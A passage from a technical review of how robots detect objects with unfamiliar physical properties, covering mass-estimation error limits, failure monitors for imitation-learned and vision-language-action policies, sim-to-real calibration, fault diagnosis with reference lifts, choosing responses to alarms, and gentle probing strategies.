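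The floor explains most of these errors. All three false alarms happened on carpet, where friction is higher, and both misses happened on plastic. Separate boundaries for the two floors would have given 19 correct decisions out of 20, but the researchers fitted those boundaries to the same 20 trials, so accuracy would probably be lower on new trials.

### How large a change can an estimate reveal?

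An error in an estimate limits how small a change the robot can reliably flag. Suppose the heaviest training object has mass L, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, with standard deviation σ₁ for familiar objects and σ₂ for unfamiliar ones. A threshold of L + 1.64σ₁ gives false alarms on 5% of estimates for an object of mass L. To detect an unfamiliar object 95% of the time, its mass must exceed L by at least

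Δ = 1.64(σ₁ + σ₂)

If the reference scale for the simulated tests of *PhyPush* is the width of the training range, 1.8 kg, the errors are about 0.04 kg within the range and 0.37 kg for heavier cubes. Δ is then about 0.7 kg, so a robot trained on objects of up to 2.0 kg could reliably flag those above roughly 2.7 kg. If the robot were as accurate outside the range as inside it, Δ would be only 0.14 kg, smaller than the 0.207 kg difference between the two blocks in the running example.

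The physical nudges give a larger limit. For boxes of up to 2.82 kg, the average errors after calibration were 0.43 to 0.61 kg, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.54 to 0.76 kg. Even if the errors grew no larger for heavier boxes, Δ would be 1.8 to 2.5 kg. With a training limit of 2.82 kg, the robot could reliably flag only boxes heavier than about 4.6 to 5.3 kg.

The estimates fall increasingly short of the true mass. The calibrated estimate for the 7.42 kg box was roughly 3.2 kg, below a threshold of 3.7 kg or more. More nudges would reduce random errors but not this systematic underestimate.

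Friction also limits how accurately mass can be estimated, because the force of a steady push depends on both. The researchers calculated that, across simulated boxes of 0.5 to 15 kg with varied friction, even an ideal estimator with an exact force reading would have an average error of 0.64 kg. Their network had an average error of 0.65 kg, so a larger network would probably not help much, though lifting the box could.

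### Alarms for policies trained by imitation

Other researchers have built monitors that watch a robot's learned policy while it works. Most of this work concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying human demonstrations instead of from rewards. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, test a monitor called FAIL-Detect on such policies. It looks for signs that the robot will fail at its task, not for unfamiliar objects.

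FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network f learns to turn observations from those runs into random noise with a known distribution. For a new observation o, consisting of image features and robot measurements, it computes

z = o + f(o) and score = ‖z‖²

Familiar observations produce ordinary noise and moderate scores, and unusual ones tend to score higher. The alarm threshold changes over the course of a run. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets how far the threshold lies above those runs' average score.

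In the physical tests, two robot arms had to either fold a red towel or stand up a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers crumpled the red towel and added a blue spatula, or gave the robot a green towel for the spill when it had trained only with white and grey ones. In another test, a person pulled the towel away during folding.

On these tasks, balanced accuracy averaged about 74% when the best scoring method for each test was chosen with hindsight. A team that had to commit to one method in advance should expect less. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not. A rate of 74% could mean that the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 32% of successful runs.

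False alarms were the main problem in unfamiliar conditions. With thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions, some methods flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. But policies can also succeed with an unfamiliar object, such as the green towel. One policy cleaned up the spill with it in 76% of 50 runs and another in 52%. If a monitor correctly flagged the towel as unfamiliar in every run, this test would count 76% of the first policy's runs as false alarms.

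Calibrating the threshold on successful runs in the new conditions generally improved the results. For the green towel, this took 20 successful runs, so it cannot help when a robot first encounters an object. The small calibration sets also weakened the guarantee on the false-alarm rate, which was meant to be 5% per run. Several of the physical tests used only 12 to 18 runs to set the width of the threshold band, and with 12 runs, conformal calibration cannot guarantee a rate below 1/13, or 7.7%.

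Most alarms came well before a successful run would normally have finished. However, Xu and colleagues timed alarms from the start of the run, not from the moment something went wrong, so premature alarms would also make a method look fast. The monitor used no touch sensors, and its scores sometimes depended mainly on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open, so it might miss a heavy object until the robot dropped it. The researchers suggest adding touch and sound.

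#### General-purpose policies

*SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies also learn from demonstrations. SAFE predicts failure from the policy's internal activity, after training on both successful and failed runs. In its simplest form, a small network gives each time step a value between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score.

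The researchers also tested SAFE on physical robots, but the figures below are AUROCs for predicting failure in simulation, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator. The monitors were trained on data from the first group of tasks but not the second.

| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
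| Mahalanobis distance from successful runs | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Noise score from Xu and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The last two monitors measure how unusual a situation is, and they lose the most accuracy on unseen tasks. A new task is unusual in itself, so it can raise both monitors' scores even when the robot succeeds. SAFE does better because it learns to ignore differences that don't lead to failure. For the same reason, SAFE would be poor at detecting an unfamiliar object that the policy handles well.

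*SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE with runs in which the researchers altered the visual scene or the wording of the instruction. These runs make the monitor more reliable when conditions change. But they don't vary how heavy or slippery an object is, so they can't replace training on objects with hidden differences.

These monitors may not transfer easily to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Demonstrations usually show only successes, so a dropped object differs from the training data. An agent that learns by trial and error may have dropped hundreds of objects during training. A monitor fitted to all the data from that training could classify another drop as normal, so engineers would have to fit it only to successful episodes.

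### When a policy relies on a wrong estimate

An adaptive policy estimates an object's properties and adjusts its actions accordingly. Zhou and colleagues showed in simulation that this can help a robot hit an object to a target. The hardware results suggest that the policy could act wrongly on an object outside the training range, because errors in its estimate affect the actions it chooses.

The network in *Nudge Before You Push* estimated the mass of the two identical-looking boxes at 0.8 to 1.9 kg for the 1.47 kg box and 1.3 to 2.4 kg for the 5.30 kg box. The ranges overlap, and both lie below 3 kg. A policy that used these estimates would treat the boxes similarly, and a check on whether the estimates were within the training range would not flag either box.

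The next action could still reveal the error. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.47, a 2.4 kg box should slide when pushed with about 11 N, while a 5.30 kg box needs about 24 N. If the robot pushes with 15 N and the box doesn't move, the estimate is wrong or something else is holding the box back. A detector can therefore check the estimate itself and also compare each outcome with what the estimate predicts.

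An estimate can also become outdated. In a simulated patrol from the same study, the robot stored the masses of boxes it had nudged. When it did not detect that any of the boxes had been swapped, the share of heavy boxes it wrongly decided to push rose from 3.3% to 16.9%.

### Taking a simulated threshold to a real robot

A threshold that works in simulation can fail on hardware even when the detector still works. Suppose the simulated slides of a familiar block have a standard deviation of 1 cm, so that a threshold of 1.96 cm gives false alarms on 5% of pushes. If real slides have a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, the same threshold gives false alarms on 19% of pushes. Engineers could keep the detector from simulation and reset its threshold with as few as 19 real pushes of familiar blocks.

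*SAFECAST* reports that a monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on physical runs did better than one trained on physical runs, which are more expensive to collect. Calibration can correct a misplaced threshold but cannot restore information the sensor never captured. The nudging study first tried a fingertip that uses a camera to measure how its soft surface deforms. Its typical peak readings ranged only from 10 to 19 N for objects of 0.74 to 12.96 kg, and a boundary fitted to them classified just 17% of cases correctly. The magnetic fingertip's peak readings followed mass much more closely.

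How contact begins also matters. In most of that study's simulated training, the finger was already moving when it hit the box, whereas the real arm moved slowly up to the box, paused against it and then pushed. The network was also used to predict which third of the box contained its centre of mass along each axis. It was right 66% to 74% of the time in simulation but only 25% to 40% of the time on the real cube, when guessing would give about 33%.

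Physical robots also cannot repeat a trial exactly. In experiments by Sinapov and colleagues, people had to put the objects back, so the robot's grip varied from trial to trial. Sensors and motors can drift over a long experiment, so if a robot completes all its trials with one object before starting the next, a detector may learn to recognise the time of day or a warm motor instead of the object. In *Cross-Tool and Cross-Behavior Perceptual Knowledge Transfer for Grounded Object Recognition*, the robot therefore worked through all 15 materials with a tool before returning to the first.

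Time limits how much of this variation a physical study can cover. Xu and colleagues evaluated their monitors on up to 2,000 runs per setting in simulation but no more than 50 on the real robots. The nudging study trained and tested its network on nearly 49,000 simulated pairs of nudges, with randomly generated boxes, but its magnetic fingertip touched only seven containers during the main data collection. With only seven containers, a conformal threshold cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 8 for a new container.

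## What does an alarm prove, and what should the robot do next?

An alarm is evidence that an object responded unusually, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose the robot commands an upward pull of 6 N and the block stays on the table. The block may be too heavy, or a weak motor may be delivering less than 6 N. The yes-or-no alarm in GalilAI, built by Sontakke and colleagues, does not distinguish these cases. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset of faults in industrial robots, includes a third possible cause, which is that someone entered the wrong payload (the weight the controller allows for when moving the arm). In the dataset, this is a separate fault from a box of unexpected weight.

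More probing does not necessarily help. A push and a lift together can distinguish extra mass from extra friction, but not extra mass from a motor that has grown weaker in every movement. The slide depends on the ratio of impulse to mass, J/m, and the rise depends on the ratio of force to mass, F/m:

rise = ½(F/m − g)t²

F is the upward force and t is how long the robot applies it. In either test, doubling the mass has the same effect as halving the push or pull. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves a more general result for motor and sensor faults. If one fault's effects on the measurements overlap with those of other faults, no fixed linear combination of the measurements and their rates of change can isolate it in that state. The robot needs another source of information, such as a separate force reading or an object of known mass.

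### A control test with a known block

The robot can repeat the lift on a 0.5 kg reference block, which a full 6 N force raises 9.9 cm in 0.3 seconds. If the reference block rises normally and the new block doesn't move, the new block is the more likely cause of the alarm. If neither rises, the robot is the more likely cause. The worn motor from the earlier example delivers 71% of the commanded force, or 4.2 N, so it could not lift the reference block, which weighs 4.9 N.

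The robot should measure how far the reference block rises, not just whether it rises. A motor that delivers 90% of the commanded force, or 5.4 N, still raises it 4.5 cm. If the robot checked only whether the block rose, it would conclude that the motor was working properly and attribute the alarm to the new block, even if that was an ordinary 0.58 kg block that a healthy motor would have raised 2.4 cm. From the 4.5 cm, the robot can work out the true force and conclude only that the new block is heavier than 0.55 kg.

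A failed reference lift does not show that the new block is ordinary, since the motor may be weak and the block may also be heavy. Engineers would have to repair or recalibrate the arm, then test the block again.

The control test can also miss faults. According to *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a worn joint may work only intermittently. If a motor fails on one lift in five, a single reference lift has an 80% chance of looking normal. Ten independent lifts would expose the fault 89% of the time.

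Other faults appear only under certain conditions. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) models errors that occur only while the robot is grasping a load and errors that grow as its temperature changes. The test might miss these errors if the reference block is light or the motor is cool. The effect of a joint error also depends on the arm's pose, so the robot should lift both blocks from the same place and in quick succession. Even then, the robot would wrongly conclude that the new block's weight caused the alarm if the block was stuck to the table, or if someone had entered the wrong payload for that block alone.

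Some sensor faults can be detected only with a second sensor. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), researchers turned the base joint of a real arm 10° out of position without changing its joint readings. A prediction model using the wrist camera estimated the offset at 10.1°. Correcting for it reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the arm's normal variation. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) distinguishes joint-sensor faults from camera faults by making a separate estimate from each sensor. If a single estimate combined the two, a fault in either sensor would produce errors for both.

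A drone in flight can test its own motors, although it has no reference block. An off-centre load or a weak rotor can tilt a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish these causes in *Excitation Operator based Fault Separation Applied to a Quadrotor UAV* by sending one rotor a constant command and comparing the thrust it produces with the thrust commanded. They then send an oscillating command to check whether ageing has slowed the rotor's response. The drone gives up control of its heading during the test, and the method limits the commands because a badly chosen one could cause further damage.

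The robot could also simulate each possible cause and check which one reproduces its sensor readings. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) reviews this approach. However, simulating a heavy block or a weak motor would reproduce the same failed lift. Even when the types of fault are known, identifying the cause can be harder than detecting a problem. The robot in *Endowing Robots with Longer-term Autonomy by Recovering from External Disturbances in Manipulation* (2018) detected anomalies with 97.9% accuracy in 72 trials and classified them with 92.8% accuracy in 71. One anomaly sometimes caused another, as when a collision made an object slip.

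### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

A policy may handle an unfamiliar object well, as some did with the green towel in the cleaning test, or fail with a familiar one. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that a learned model can make poor predictions on rare inputs even when test conditions match training conditions. They argue that engineers should judge an error by its effect on the whole robot. For a delivery drone, failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree.

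In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) call new conditions out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. A heavier block that the robot handles as well as before would not count as out of distribution.

Their training method gives an upper limit C̄ on the policy's expected cost under training conditions. After n attempts in new conditions, the detector computes

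Δ = average cost − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) − C̄

and raises an alarm if Δ is positive. The square root is a margin for bad luck, and δ′ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small.

In one experiment, a policy learned in simulation to grasp 500 mugs. A failed grasp counted as 1 and a successful one as 0, and C̄ was 0.10 with 99% confidence. Allowing a further 4% chance of error brings the total to 5%. If the robot fails to grasp three bowls in a row, Δ = 1 − 0.73 − 0.10 = 0.17, which is enough for an alarm. In the physical tests, the detector flagged bowls after three attempts.

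The definition suits a robot that has started work in a new kitchen better than one deciding about a single block. After one attempt, the margin is 1.27, so even a complete failure cannot trigger an alarm. If the bowls were fragile, three might break before the robot changed its behaviour.

The detector can also declare conditions safe or return "unknown". Declaring the bowls safe at the same confidence would take at least 161 successful grasps, because the margin must shrink to 0.10 or less. The detector would therefore usually return "unknown" for a long time, even if the robot never dropped a bowl.

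The result also depends on what the cost includes. In this experiment, a grasp succeeded if the robot lifted the object 10 cm without touching it with the gripper's palm, so a grasp that cracked a mug could count as a success. A novelty score can give a warning before any failure, and the cost can then be used to check whether the warning mattered. It would make sense for the robot to become more cautious after a novelty alarm and use later results to decide whether to stay cautious.

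### Choosing a response

| Response | Sensible when | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Staying still is safe | Lost working time |
| Hand over to a person | Someone can respond in time and see what is wrong | That person's time, and perhaps less attention to later alarms |
| Probe more gently | The object can tolerate light contact | Seconds or minutes, plus a small risk of damage |
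| Switch to a cautious controller | The same precautions suit every likely cause | Slower work |
| Adapt the policy | The change is lasting and practice is safe | Training time, and possibly worse handling of ordinary objects |

Stopping is not always safe. A robot that freezes while tilting an open bottle will keep pouring. Sinha and colleagues warn that a drone's emergency landing must not put it on a busy road. For a robot arm, they suggest declining to handle unfamiliar objects instead of risking damage. This works best if the alarm comes before the arm lifts the object off the table.

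Sontakke and colleagues propose handing control to a human operator, but this is worthwhile only if enough alarms are correct. Suppose mishandling an unfamiliar object wastes 30 minutes on average, and an operator can prevent this but takes 10 minutes to respond. Calling the operator saves time only if more than a third of alarms are correct. In the earlier example with 1 unfamiliar object in 100, only 15% of alarms were correct.

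A second probe could make calling someone worthwhile. If it takes a minute and has the same error rates as the first, and the two probes' errors are independent, about 77% of the objects that trigger both alarms will be unfamiliar. Calling a person only after two alarms then takes an average of 2.8 minutes per first alarm and saves 4.2 minutes. But a weak motor could make an ordinary block trigger both alarms, so the errors would not be independent. The reference lift is therefore a better second step than repeating the same probe.

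The right precaution depends on what caused the alarm. A tighter grip helps with a heavy or slippery object but may crush a fragile one. Moving slowly and keeping the object close to the table suits more of the possible causes.

Adapting requires the most evidence, because the robot may otherwise learn from an accident. *ε-WM* (2026) updates a forward model after lasting changes in payload, friction or motor strength, and its tests also include brief impacts. In one example, after friction in an arm's joints fell by 62%, the model predicted the arm's position 40 steps ahead with an average error of 6.5 cm, compared with 23.7 cm for another adaptive method.

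Adaptation can be slow. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), a legged robot with a broken leg had to move for about 30 minutes to collect the 7,000 steps of data for retraining its model of itself. The robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) adapts in less than two minutes. It skips diagnosis, which the researchers say is often wrong, and tries different behaviours until one works despite the damage. This trial and error may be acceptable for a robot learning to limp, but not for one holding a glass that a failed attempt could break.

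### Probing without breaking the object

Lifting or striking an unknown object can break or spill it, so a robot should start with the gentlest probe and stop as soon as it has enough evidence. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, describes such a sequence for a two-fingered gripper with a simple pressure sensor on each finger:

1. Close slowly until both fingers register contact.
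2. Squeeze in small steps, stopping if the object deforms too much, and estimate its stiffness.
3. Choose a grip force according to the stiffness, then lift.
4. Relax the grip until the object starts to slip, then tighten it at once. This gives the minimum safe force.
5. Increase the force slowly towards a calculated maximum, stopping if the object gives way.

Han's system uses these limits only to control the grip, but a detector for unfamiliar objects could compare each step with the same step on known objects. The minimum force depends on weight divided by friction, so a difference in that force would not show which of the two had changed. A 0.707 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 against the fingers slips at about the same force as a 0.5 kg block with a coefficient of 0.28.

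Finding the maximum risks damaging the object. Han notes that the calculated value may be too high for soft objects, and that thin cardboard or aluminium can behave like a spring over a certain range of force, then give way and deform permanently. The sensor registers the drop in resistance only after this damage has occurred. A robot that only needs to recognise an unfamiliar object can skip this step.

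A fixed force limit is simpler but needs a safety margin. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) set its limit by pushing a robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each was substantially damaged, three times per object, then averaging the largest force from each trial and rounding up to 6 N. At least one trial must therefore have caused damage without exceeding 6 N, so a limit meant to prevent damage should be below the lowest of these forces. The study limited the peak force at one contact, which is most likely to cause damage, and separately limited the net force because the touch sensors did not cover the whole arm.

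Gentler probes also give less information. Halving the standard push shortens the slides of the 0.5 and 0.707 kg blocks to 3.2 and 1.6 cm. If the scatter between pushes is still 1 cm, the difference between the blocks falls from 6.3 standard deviations to 1.6, so the robot needs about 16 gentle pushes to match the evidence from one standard push. For lifting, a small height helps more, because a 0.707 kg block that falls 5 mm hits the table with one sixtieth of the energy of one that falls 30 cm.

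Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, let a robot choose how far to go. In their example, a robot must move among identical-looking bottles with different masses and friction without tipping any of them too far. It starts from positions known to be safe and predicts the tipping angle at new ones. It moves to a new position only if

predicted angle + β × uncertainty ≤ maximum angle

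where β sets the level of caution. With a maximum of 15° and β = 2, a predicted angle of 8° is acceptable if its uncertainty is 3° but not if it is 4°. Each observation reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the safe region can grow.

The method assumes that the tipping angle changes smoothly from one position to the next, at least within the safe range. A loose lid could fall off without a gradual change beforehand to warn the robot. The robot can also lower β when it gets stuck, which lets it finish more tasks at a higher risk of tipping a bottle.

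### Objects that pass the probes and then change

Someone could build a block that responds normally to every probe but differently in use. For example, a latch inside might release a loose weight when the robot tilts the block past 45°. If the robot tests new blocks only by pushing them and lifting them straight up, this block will pass.

A limited literature search found no published test of an object that behaves normally at first and changes later. *AdvGrasp* (2025) alters the shapes of objects to make them harder to lift or hold steady, and *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) includes eight 3D-printed objects with shapes designed to be difficult in its physical tests. Both sets of objects are difficult from the first grasp.

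Choosing probes at random would make it harder to design a block that passes them all. If a share q of the available probes triggers the hidden behaviour, n independent random probes find it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each probe independently has a probability q = 10% of revealing an unfamiliar response, 29 probes give a 95% chance of finding one. With q = 1%, the same chance requires 299 probes, and that much handling might damage an ordinary object.

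Random choice doesn't help if q is zero, which could happen if the trigger is a force too high for safe probing, an hour's delay or the hundredth lift. A block with its own sensors could also distinguish short, careful probes from ordinary work. Making probes resemble the task would help against this, but the robot would still need to keep comparing the block's responses with its predictions during use. It could then detect the latch opening, though perhaps too late to keep hold of the block.
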